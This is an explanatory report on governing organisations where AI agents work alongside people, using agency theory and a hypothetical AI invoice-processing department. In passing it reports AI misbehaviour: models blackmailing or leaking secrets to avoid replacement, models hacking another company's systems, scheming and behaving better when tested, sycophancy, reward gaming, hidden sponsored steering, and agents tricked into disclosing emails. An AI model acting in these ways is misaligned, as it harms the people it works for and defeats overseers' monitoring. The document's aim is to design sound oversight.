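# Governing organisations with human and AI members: delegation, oversight and accountability

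## Organisations with human and AI members

In a mixed organisation, both people and AI agents have tasks and some authority to act. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, such as an email account or a payment system, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Governing a mixed organisation means settling who may make decisions, what an AI agent may see and do, who checks its work and who answers for the result. Firms and public bodies have long used job descriptions, signing limits, audits and, as a last resort, dismissal to settle these matters among people. AI agents differ from people in what they know, how fast they work and what they pursue, so it is an open question how many of these methods still work in a mixed organisation.

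### What makes an AI agent a member

Most AI agents that firms now use are built on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines such an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to progress with the task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and the scaffold gives the model its tools, its memory and its connections to other services. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. A firm that buys its AI agent from a developer can rarely alter the model, but it can usually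 choose what the scaffold connects the model to and where the harness requires approval. A good part of governance consists of making those choices.

The same technology can be a tool in one firm and a member of another. An employee who has a chatbot draft a letter is still its author. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "AI employee" for an AI agent that an organisation has given a standing role, for example access to data, a fixed set of tasks or some authority to act. Such an agent produces the work, and people review, supervise or approve it.

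### How common mixed organisations are

Emma Wiles of Boston University and her co-authors at the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers for that study, released in a preliminary version in March 2026. Of these managers, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a workflow chart, and 31% said its leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an account for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the managers worked in the United States, Canada and the European Union.

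These figures are shares of managers, not firms. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, about 60% had graduate degrees, and the practice was most common in large firms, in technology and in financial services, so the share among all employers may well be lower. Listing an AI agent on an organisation chart also proves little about its authority. One firm may list an agent that only drafts memos, while another lets unlisted software send payments. The label can still do harm, since in an experiment in the same study, managers whose firms list AI agents caught fewer errors in documents they believed an "AI employee" had written. According to BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a separate survey of 8,989 respondents, the integration of AI agents into workflows has more than doubled since 2025, and in BCG's judgement oversight and accountability lag far behind.

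Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an extreme and unusually well documented case. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures the company published that September. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Over the month it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from a stock-market filing that, at the rates Anthropic charges customers, its own use of Claude has cost more than its staff every month since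 April 2026, excluding pay in shares.

The number of agents and the price of running them don't show how much the agents decide. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. METR, an independent research organisation, examined the company's research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff founded partly as a joke, is at the other extreme. Krass reports that Ratliff is the only person in the company and that AI agents fill every other post, including those of his two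 co-founders.

### An invoice department

Most mixed organisations will look more ordinary than either of these. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a firm's finance department uses an AI purchasing agent to process 1,000 supplier invoices a day and a second AI agent to check them. One finance manager supervises both agents. She needs 6 minutes to review an invoice properly, so she can review at most 80 in an 8-hour day. The other 920 either go through without a human check or wait.

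Wiles and colleagues sketch a similar department. To process an invoice, the AI agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, then matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it ordered and at what price. It drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or an unusual quantity, and recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the invoice. In routine cases it may ask for missing documents or schedule the invoice for the next payment run without approval, but a manager must sign before the firm pays. If the invented firm kept this signing rule, its finance manager would sign for 1,000 invoices a day after reading 80 of them.

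### Principals and delegates

Economists had a theory of this kind of arrangement half a century before there were AI purchasing agents. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another to perform a service on its behalf and gives it some authority to decide. Economists call the second party the agent, but "delegate" is the safer word when AI agents are also under discussion, and it covers anyone, human or AI, who acts for a principal. An AI agent signs no contract, but Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) point out in *Agency Theory* that the theory uses the contract as an organising metaphor and counts informal understandings as well as written terms. For the AI purchasing agent, the equivalent of a contract is its instructions, its permissions and the checks on its work.

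One person can be both principal and delegate. The finance manager is the firm's delegate and the principal of the two AI agents. The firm will hold her accountable for their mistakes.

Delegation causes trouble because the delegate does not bear the full consequences of what it does. Jensen and Meckling had company managers in mind. A manager who owns a tenth of the shares and spends 100 dollars of the firm's money on her own comfort loses only 10 of them herself, so she will spend more freely than the other shareholders would like. The damage from this, together with the expense of containing it, is the agency cost, and it has three parts:

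- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the delegate. In the invoice department they include the manager's hours of review and the running cost of the second AI agent.
- Bonding costs are what the delegate spends on guaranteeing its good conduct. A human accountant might pay for a professional certificate or accept a clause that makes her repay losses. An AI agent has nothing of its own to pledge, so any guarantee has to come from the company that sells it.
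- The residual loss is the harm that remains after all the monitoring and bonding, such as a duplicate invoice that the firm pays twice.

The aim is to minimise the sum of the three costs, not the residual loss alone. Suppose an hour of the manager's time costs the firm 60 dollars and covers ten invoices. If those ten reviews prevent 200 dollars of wrong payments on average, they are worth doing. If they prevent only 30 dollars, the firm loses less by letting the errors through. A well-governed department will therefore still pay some wrong invoices, and an error alone does not show bad governance.

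These costs arise from two gaps in what the principal knows. The first is hidden information, facts that the delegate knows and the principal does not, including the delegate's own aims. When such facts exist before the contract, economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. For example, a firm that cannot tell a careful applicant from a careless one may hire the wrong one. Zhang and Papagiannidis list remedies that include interviews, references, trial assignments and probation. The second gap is hidden action, conduct by the delegate that the principal cannot observe. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. It arises once the work has begun and requires three conditions: the delegate knows more about its own conduct than the principal does, its interests differ from the principal's, and the contract cannot cover every case. For example, when a clerk approves an invoice,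 the manager does not know whether the clerk opened the purchase order or only glanced at the total.

A firm can record each of an AI agent's actions, which no clerk would tolerate, but this does little to close the second gap if nobody reads the log, because the actions stay about as hidden. Reading the log takes far more effort than recording it. Agency theory has always treated information as something a principal can buy, and figures from Anthropic give a sense of the cost at scale, since software examines everything there and people look at some 50 cases a week.

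### Information, speed and goals

Principal-agent theory was developed to describe relationships between people. It assumes that the delegate knows things the principal does not, and that the two want partly different things. Both assumptions also hold for AI agents, but in a different way. The speed of AI agents is a further issue, which the theory hardly mentions.

Either a manager or an AI agent may have information that the other lacks. An AI purchasing agent with access to the firm's records can quickly compare an invoice with every earlier invoice from the same supplier, and therefore knows more about the case than the manager does. But the manager knows more about the context, for example that the supplier's warehouse flooded last week and that a director agreed by telephone to pay extra for a substitute delivery. No document mentions either fact, so the AI agent flags a correct invoice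 as an overcharge. Here the manager, as principal, holds the hidden information, so the department needs ways to get information to its AI agents as well as from them.

A further gap concerns the delegate itself. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of AI agents as "jagged" compared with those of people, very strong in some areas and weak in others. The agents may also invent answers, lose track of a long task, misstate their confidence, or respond differently after a small change in the wording of an instruction. A manager who sees a clerk solve a difficult tax case can safely assume that the clerk can read a date, but she cannot assume the same of an AI agent. A trial period, one of the standard remedies for adverse selection, therefore reveals less about an agent than about a person, because an agent that handles invoices well in the trial may still fail at other tasks.

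AI agents have almost all of the advantage in speed. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian press account of a company study, reports that by August 2026 the agents Anthropic's employees were directing ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. The figure counts computing and tool use and does not measure the quality of the output. The company estimates that reading all of the output could take some teams more than half of the working week. Speed also lets a mistake do more damage before someone notices it. A clerk who misunderstands a discount rule applies it wrongly to a few invoices before a colleague notices. The AI purchasing agent applies it wrongly to 125 invoices in an hour if it spreads its 1,000 invoices over the manager's working day. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*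 for the point that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an AI agent fails.

Speed is less of an advantage when nobody can quickly check the work. Reid and colleagues observe that AI agents do best in programming, where tests expose errors almost immediately, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. Invoices fall somewhere between the two, because software can verify a sum instantly, but someone in the warehouse has to confirm that the goods that arrived were the ones the firm needed.

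Goals are the hardest of the three to compare. An AI agent draws no salary, wants no promotion and does not slack off, so several classic conflicts between employer and employee disappear, but others arise. What an AI agent pursues depends on its training and instructions, and can differ from what the principal wants. This difference is called misalignment, and it can occur without ill will. For example, an AI purchasing agent trained to close cases quickly may approve doubtful invoices because approving an invoice closes the case, while querying it keeps the case open. Reid and colleagues use "pursuing objectives" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying understanding or intent. The firm loses the same money either way. The problem has already occurred in practice. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some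 of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Employees have interests of their own, such as pay, reputation, free time and colleagues, and agency theory exists because these can differ from the firm's. AI agents can add fear for their jobs. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose leadership described AI as a teammate or as automation were more eager to adopt it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the firm would use it. A finance manager who expects the AI purchasing agent to replace her has some reason to report its errors readily. If her bonus depends on the number of invoices the department clears, she has a reason to overlook them. The firm needs her judgement of the AI agents, but she has a personal stake in what she reports.

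### What the invoice department has to settle

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Suppose a firm receives an invoice for 40,000 dollars, 5,000 more than the purchase order allows. Its AI purchasing agent might predict that the higher price is legitimate, recommend that the manager pay, decide whether to pay, or send the money. The firm can allow one of these acts and forbid the next. It can also set limits by amount or type of case, so that the agent handles small discrepancies and the manager handles large ones.

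Darapaneni and colleagues divide an AI system's authority into access to data and the rights to draw inferences, use tools and act. The AI purchasing agent clearly needs to read the purchase orders. It is less clear whether it should infer from late deliveries that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, email the supplier, or change the bank account to which the firm sends the 40,000 dollars. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also increases the damage a mistake can do.

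The second AI agent can check the first agent's work as fast as it is produced, but the manager cannot. However, the second agent is also a delegate, with hidden information and hidden actions of its own, and if both agents run on the same model, they may well overlook the same errors. The manager's 80 reviews a day are the only human check in the department, so the firm has to choose which invoices the manager reviews.

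Last, someone has to answer for the payment if it is wrong. The firm can withhold a clerk's bonus or dismiss him, but neither measure means anything to an AI agent. Matthew Kropp of BCG, who co-wrote the survey, concludes that a person must be responsible for the process, in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. In the invoice department the obvious person is the finance manager, but she had no time to open 920 of the day's invoices, and she may have had no say in how many the AI purchasing agent was to process. The executive who set that number and the company that sold the agent could also be held responsible.

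## Incentives and contracts when the delegate is an AI agent

Much of principal-agent theory concerns how large a delegate's bonus should be and when a bonus does harm. This part of the theory mostly does not apply to AI agents, because they have no use for a bonus. The parts on measurement, gaps in instructions and limits to the delegate's freedom apply better.

### The linear contract

In the standard model of hidden action, the principal sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a lecture note on moral hazard, has the principal offer a fixed salary, a, and a share of output, b:

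pay = a + b × output

Output is the delegate's effort plus luck. Luck averages zero, and its variance measures how widely it swings. Effort costs the delegate c × effort² ÷ 2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The delegate dislikes uncertain income (r measures how much) and can reject the contract.

An extra unit of effort earns the delegate b and costs c × effort, so the delegate works up to the point where effort = b ÷ c. A larger share therefore buys more effort. It also makes the delegate's income depend more on luck, and the principal has to make up for that with extra salary of r × b² × variance ÷ 2. After this compensation and the cost of effort, the two parties have b ÷ c − b² ÷ 2c − r × b² × variance ÷ 2 to divide between them. The share that makes this sum largest is

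b = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × variance)

Suppose the firm pays a clerk a share of the overcharges he recovers. If r × c × variance equals 1, the best share is half. If suppliers' mistakes become more erratic and the variance triples, the best share falls to a quarter. A clerk who did not mind risk would keep every dollar and pay the firm a fixed fee for the job.

Georgiadis points out that the linear contract is not the best even in this model. A nearly ideal contract pays a high wage unless output falls below a very low threshold, and then punishes the delegate severely. Over a longer period, however, the delegate can stop working once output has passed the threshold. Economists keep using the linear contract because it is simple and harder to game.

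Every term presupposes something about the delegate:

| Term | What it presupposes | The AI purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output, b | The delegate wants money | It cannot own or spend any |
| Risk aversion, r | The delegate has an income that can fall | It has no income |
| Cost of effort, c | The delegate bears the cost of working harder | Someone else pays for the computing |
| Variance | Luck hides how careful the delegate was | Unchanged: a month without errors may be care or luck |
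| Salary, a | The delegate could refuse and work elsewhere | It cannot refuse |

Only the variance carries over unchanged to an AI agent. If r is zero, the formula gives b = 1, the strongest possible incentive, even though no payment has any effect on the agent.

The cost of effort still exists, but it falls on the company that sells the AI agent. If the firm pays a flat monthly fee, every extra check the agent runs reduces the vendor's margin. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists quietly giving fewer computing resources to customers who pay less as one way a provider might serve itself. The vendor has money, can refuse a contract and bears the cost of effort, so the linear contract fits it quite well. The firm could pay it for each invoice the agent processes correctly, but the firm would need to know which invoices those are.

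### Several tasks, one of them easy to measure

A target for an AI agent can go wrong in the same way as a bonus for a person. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a delegate who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well. In their example, paying teachers by their students' test scores would draw effort towards the tested skills and away from curiosity and creative thinking. They show that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even if some of the work can be measured well and the delegate would respond strongly to a bonus. Their analysis does not require the delegate to be risk-averse. The problem can arise whenever the principal cannot observe the true benefit of the work well enough to reward it directly.

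*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the result to AI. It treats the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, as the counterpart of pay. A developer who rewards a self-driving car for speed, which is easy to measure, may have to keep that reward weak so that it doesn't outweigh the much less reliable reward for considerate driving. Sometimes it is better to omit a measurable outcome from the reward.

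Suppose 60 of the 1,000 invoices that the invoice department handles in a day need a query to the supplier, and suppliers take a few days to answer. The firm instructs the AI purchasing agent to close as many cases as possible by evening. If the agent sends the 60 queries, it closes 940 cases. If it approves the doubtful invoices instead, it closes all 1,000 and the dashboard shows an empty queue. If the doubtful invoices overcharge by 200 dollars on average, approving them costs the firm 12,000 dollars a day.

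The human version of the argument depends on limited attention, since an hour spent on test preparation can't be spent on discussion. Software that can process a thousand invoices may not face that limit, but speed and accuracy call for opposite actions on the same invoice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a closer parallel from the economic literature, in which a repair shop rewards its mechanics for completed repairs and they mislead customers about which repairs are needed.

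Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies don't all involve money. The principal can drop the bonus for the measurable task, which here means deleting the closing target. It can restrict what the delegate may do, because constraints can replace incentives where performance is hard to assess. It can also redesign the jobs so that one worker has the easily measured tasks, another has the rest, and no task is shared. A firm would have to hire or retrain people to split a job this way. With AI agents, it can set up a second copy with different instructions, giving the first the routine matching and a speed target and the second the discrepancies and no target.

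### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Removing a bad target doesn't settle what the instructions should have contained. A complete contract would specify what the delegate receives for every action in every situation, and no one can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons economists give: people cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and some facts are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

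Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of the reasons contracts are incomplete have parallels in the design of AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. They conclude that such misspecification of rewards is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this reading, misalignment is a normal condition to manage, as a firm manages the gaps in an employment contract.

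People fill gaps in contracts with what lawyers call implied terms. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room but doesn't mention the vase in her way. She walks around the vase because she knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that listing the right norms in advance would solve this, because the right act depends on the case. Breaking the vase would be acceptable, for example, if the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment.

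The example of the robot and the vase comes from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues (2016) and assumes a narrow reward. A modern language model has learned from a great deal of text about vases, manners and invoices, so it will often recognise an implied term that a narrow reward would miss. If a supplier's email announces a new bank account on the day a 40,000-dollar payment is due, an AI purchasing agent may well recognise a common kind of fraud. However, a worker's implied term depends on the worker both knowing what others expect and facing consequences for ignoring it. Language models have made great progress on knowing what others expect, but they still face no consequences for ignoring it, so a firm that relies on its agent's common sense has no other safeguard when that fails.

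One advantage of delegating to an AI agent is that the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions overnight, without having to pay for consent as it might when changing an employee's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a much more capable system might resist such a change to protect its existing goals, but they call this part of their analysis speculative.

### The case against incentives

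The argument that incentives fail for AI agents has four premises:

1. An AI agent values no pay.
2. It fears no dismissal.
3. Its principal cannot read it from the inside.
4. A company other than the one that deploys it has trained it.

The law of agency, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, supports three ways of controlling a delegate: incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. Drawing on economics and law, Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that all three have problems when the delegate is an AI agent.

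The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observe that robots maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A developer could perhaps build an AI agent that cares about its own money, but the agent would then have a reason to put its own gain ahead of its principal's. As the philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued, this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. The premise about pay therefore holds in practice, even if a developer could make it false.

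Dismissing a clerk removes him from the work, and the prospect of dismissal makes him careful beforehand. Switching off an AI agent also removes it from the work, though Kolt notes that this may be costly where much depends on the agent. There is less reason to expect the prospect of being switched off to make an agent careful, because AI agents don't by default value money or freedom and are not sensitive to disgrace. However, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested, in at least some cases, resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Those models did respond to the threat of removal, but not in a way that is useful to a manager.

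An AI agent's opacity would not by itself defeat incentive theory. A manager cannot read a clerk's mind either, and economists developed pay for results because effort is hard to observe. Kolt points out that developers can look at an AI agent's intermediate reasoning steps, which no employer can do with a person. Rauba and colleagues reply that these steps may not reflect how the model really reached its decision. Opacity matters more with an AI agent because paying for results, the usual answer to it, is not available.

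Kolt's most useful point is that incentives address failures of motivation, such as a chief executive enriching herself at the shareholders' expense, while AI agents often fail through lack of competence. For instance, a customer service agent may meet an unfamiliar question and give the wrong answer about company policy, which a bonus would not prevent. This counts against incentives but not against agency theory as a whole, which also covers choosing a delegate who can do the work.

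Kolt also sees limits to monitoring. A principal who checks everything gives up the benefit of delegating, and AI agents that monitor other AI agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Monitoring can only find problems, so someone still has to act on them.

### Several principals at once

The fourth premise is the most problematic, because the linear contract has exactly one principal. Cheong and colleagues count at least four parties that shape what an AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer builds the software around it, and the user gives the instructions. The first three can each build in their own preferences, which the user usually cannot see. Cheong and colleagues conclude that the principal is indeterminate.

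In a study of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when the operator gave them hidden instructions to do so, and concealed the sponsorship from the user. If the vendor of the AI purchasing agent also runs a marketplace, the agent could suggest a replacement supplier that pays the vendor a commission, and the finance manager would see only a reasonable suggestion.

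Outsiders can also become principals of a sort. A language model processes all its input text in the same way and cannot reliably verify who wrote it. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. Similarly, the purchasing agent could treat a demand for immediate payment in an outsider's invoice as an instruction.

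Agency law also has rules for human delegates who serve several principals. A trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially, and a delegate may usually act for parties with opposing interests only if all of them consent. Kolt doubts that this rule can work for a popular AI agent, whose principals may number in the millions. He also raises the case of two customers whose AI agents, both developed and operated by one company, negotiate a price with each other. This would happen in the invoice department if the firm's supplier had bought its billing agent from the same vendor as the firm.

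Some AI agents can also extend the chain of delegation by starting other AI agents to help with a task. Under the common law, a delegate may normally appoint a further delegate only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Unless the firm has settled in advance whether its AI agents may do so, the manager may not know how many delegates she has.

### A delegate that agrees too much

Principal-agent theory assumes that the delegate's goals differ from the principal's. Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, argues that AI agents can fail in the opposite way, by going along with the principal even when she is wrong. This comes from a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training rewards the language model for answers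 that the second model scores highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which raters chose flattering answers over correct ones at significant rates, and explains that the second model then learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Aradhyamath argues that a principal's error returns to her as a finished result. She cannot correct the agent because she cannot see inside it, the agent agrees with her instead of correcting her, and people tend to accept a machine's output without properly evaluating it. For example, if the finance manager tells the purchasing agent that a supplier is always reliable, the agent may approve that supplier's duplicate invoice and cite her remark as the reason.

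This is a serious problem for the invoice department, but it does not overturn the theory's assumption that the manager's and agent's aims diverge. The manager wants correct payments, while training has steered the agent towards winning her approval, so it is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Firms have always had employees who tell the boss what she wants to hear. Unlike them, the agent gains nothing from this, so the manager can't spot the problem by asking who benefits.

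According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some forms of over-agreement can grow stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but most of the earlier evidence is observational and does not separate the possible causes. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Aradhyamath's claim that an agent trained this way can no longer tell its user she is wrong. The same paper proposes a change to the training that prevents the increase. A finance manager can more simply ask the agent for its assessment before she gives her own.

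### The case for treating AI agents as delegates

Rauba and colleagues defend the theory against most of these doubts. They consider systems in which a person or an AI agent splits a task among several AI agents and combines their results. Such a system meets the conditions of a principal-agent problem, whatever the agents are made of, if they hold information the supervisor cannot easily observe and their goals can conflict with the supervisor's.

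Both conditions are plausible for AI agents. Each agent works with its own documents and a limited memory, and a supervisor that read everything would be doing the work itself. For conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues point to evidence of scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an aim that conflicts with the principal's. They match two types of scheming, which AI researchers have named separately, to the two classic problems. An agent that secretly acts against the principal now is an example of moral hazard. An agent that behaves well until it gains more trust and freedom is an example of adverse selection, with deployment corresponding to signing the contract.

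In one example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether the miner works hard, but hard work makes a rich find more likely. Under a fixed wage, the miner takes it easy and the owner's expected profit is 1,000 dollars. A bonus of 100 dollars for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433 dollars.

The example also exposes the gap in their argument, because they never identify anything that could serve as the 100 dollars for an AI agent. They mention reputation scores, tournaments and internal prediction markets as topics for research, and concede that changes to the training reward have not stopped models from developing self-preservation goals. They argue that an AI agent can be treated as rational because developers train it to maximise an objective. Yet a system trained with rewards need not take new rewards into account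 when it is at work.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game, offers a more useful distinction. Transfer rules determine what each party receives or pays, while decision rules determine which outcomes are possible. Kolt's objections apply almost entirely to transfer rules. The firm can use a decision rule to bar the purchasing agent from changing bank details, and that rule works whether or not the agent cares about anything.

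### Testing both accounts on the invoice agent

Suppose the purchasing agent approves too many doubtful invoices. If Kolt's emphasis on competence is right, the agent does not recognise the problem with them. If Rauba and colleagues are right, the agent is pursuing a conflicting goal and may be hiding the result. The firm can find out more by running the agent on 1,000 past invoices, including 60 that the firm knows should have been queried.

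Suppose that, with neutral instructions, the agent queries 45 of the 60 cases it should query. It misses the other 15 because it lacks competence, so the firm needs a better agent or must keep such cases away from this one. When told to close cases quickly, the agent queries only 15. The target has therefore reduced queries by 30, and deleting it should bring them back. The firm then repeats the second run and tells the agent that someone will inspect every case. If the agent now queries 40, it behaves better when it expects a check, as the theory of hidden action predicts. If it still queries 15, the firm has evidence that the agent follows a bad instruction but no sign of concealment.

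A good result in this test is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Rauba and colleagues note, some models try to work out whether they are being tested and adapt to it. The firm can reduce this risk by mixing the known cases into the daily work.

Where two AI agents work together, the approach of Rauba and colleagues addresses a problem that Kolt's point about competence misses. If the purchasing agent writes a summary for the checking agent, it determines what the checker learns. A summary that reports a match with the purchase order but doesn't mention that the delivery note is missing will pass, whether the agent left this out by mistake or on purpose. In either case, the checker should receive the original documents, and the firm doesn't first have to settle whether the omission was deliberate.

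### What remains without pay

**Choice of delegate.** A firm cannot rely on a bonus to improve a mediocre AI agent, so selection matters more than it does with a human delegate. The firm can compare several agents on its own past invoices. It should repeat the comparison when the vendor updates the model, since an update may amount to a new delegate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well its goals match the principal's, because a badly aligned system loses more when humans intervene. They add that such a system could exploit this by asking only where little is at stake. The manager should therefore check which invoices the agent refers to her, as well as how many.

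Limits on the data an AI agent can access and the actions it can take are decision rules that work without its cooperation. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, restrictions are most valuable where performance is hardest to measure. A firm could, for example, let the agent close only invoices that match their purchase orders and delivery notes.

Monitoring a human clerk works partly through fear of being caught. Suppose a clerk can save himself 100 dollars' worth of trouble by skipping a query, but his manager reviews a random 8% of cases and fines him 2,000 dollars if she catches him. The expected fine is 160 dollars, so he sends the query. The same review rate does not deter an AI agent. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and wrongly approves 60, her 80 reviews will catch about 5 of the errors, and the other 55 will go through. Her reviews reduce future errors only if she uses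 what she finds to change the agent's instructions or permissions, and a single correction can then apply to every similar invoice from the next day on.

**Allocation of decisions.** No instruction covers every case, so someone must have the authority to decide the rest. In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect its value most. That party becomes the owner and bears the consequences. An AI agent cannot own the invoice department or bear its losses, which is a reason to reserve unforeseen cases for the finance manager. However, the agent usually knows the case better, because it has read the file and she has not.

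## The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, make a distinction that an organisation chart doesn't show. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. Real authority usually goes to whoever holds the information, so a finance manager who reserves the difficult invoices for herself may still have little influence over them. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve the projects that their own divisions propose with little scrutiny. A superior can always reject a subordinate's proposal, but she has good reason to accept it if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same thing.

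The manager exercises formal authority when she signs an invoice, but her real authority depends on how often she knows enough to choose something other than what the agent proposed.

### What the right to decide is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a delegate choose one project from several that look alike until someone investigates them. In the invoice department, the projects are the ways of handling a doubtful invoice, such as paying it in full, paying only the price on the purchase order, or returning the goods. Four quantities matter:

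- B is what the principal gains from the option she would choose if she knew the facts.
- α is the share of B that she gains from the option the delegate prefers.
- E is the probability that the principal finds out what each option is worth.
- e is the same probability for the delegate.

If neither finds out, they do nothing and gain nothing, because a blind choice could be very costly. A principal who keeps the right to decide picks her own favourite when she knows the facts and otherwise accepts the delegate's proposal, if he has one:

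value of keeping authority = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If she gives the right away, the delegate picks his favourite when he knows the facts and otherwise follows her suggestion, if she has one:

value of giving it away = e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

Suppose the department has 60 doubtful invoices a day. The manager has time to study 18 of them, so E is 0.3. The agent works out 54, so e is 0.9. Handling an invoice the way she wants is worth 100 dollars, and the agent's preferred choice is worth 80 on average.

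| Who knows the facts | Share of cases | Value if the manager decides | Value if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | 100 | 80 |
| Only the manager | 3% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the agent | 63% | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 80.40 | 75.00 |

The right to decide makes a difference only when the manager and the agent both know the facts. It is worth 20 dollars in each of those cases, which averages 5.40 dollars over all cases, or 324 dollars a day. The manager signs for every payment, but she makes the choice on only 18 of the 60 invoices. The agent's choice prevails on about 38, and the other 4 stay on hold.

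As long as the probabilities stay fixed, keeping authority is never worse than giving it away. Aghion and Tirole's case for giving it away depends on how the delegate reacts. A clerk who expects his manager to overrule him has less reason to study the file. Suppose he works out 70% of the cases when the manager has the last word. Keeping authority is then worth $69.20 a case to her, and she does better by handing it over if that raises the share of cases he works out above about 78%. A delegate may also accept lower pay in return for control over matters he cares about, such as how he dresses for work.

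An AI agent does not read an invoice more carefully because it has the last word, and it has no pay to give up, so neither reason applies to it. The remaining reason to delegate is to save the manager's time. The model leaves out the time it takes to sign, but signing the department's other 940 invoices at 30 seconds each would take her nearly eight hours a day. She and the agent would almost always make the same decision on these routine invoices, so α is close to 1 and her right to decide is worth almost nothing. The firm should let the agent close them and require her signature only on the other 60.

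Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that nobody can formally delegate decision rights inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A firm can also withdraw an AI agent's permission overnight, but it cannot so easily recall money that has left its account. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement for such cases, in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the act afterwards at a cost. If reclaiming an overpayment takes 50 dollars' worth of staff time, the manager will reclaim 200 dollars but not 20. The agent then has the final say over every error smaller than the cost of undoing it. This also matters for designs that widen an agent's authority in stages.

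### Why the right to overrule decays

The example fixes the share of invoices the manager studies, but in the model the principal chooses how much to find out. If she knows the facts, she gains B. If she doesn't, she still gains e × α × B on average by accepting the delegate's proposals. Her gain from finding out is the difference:

B × (1 − e × α)

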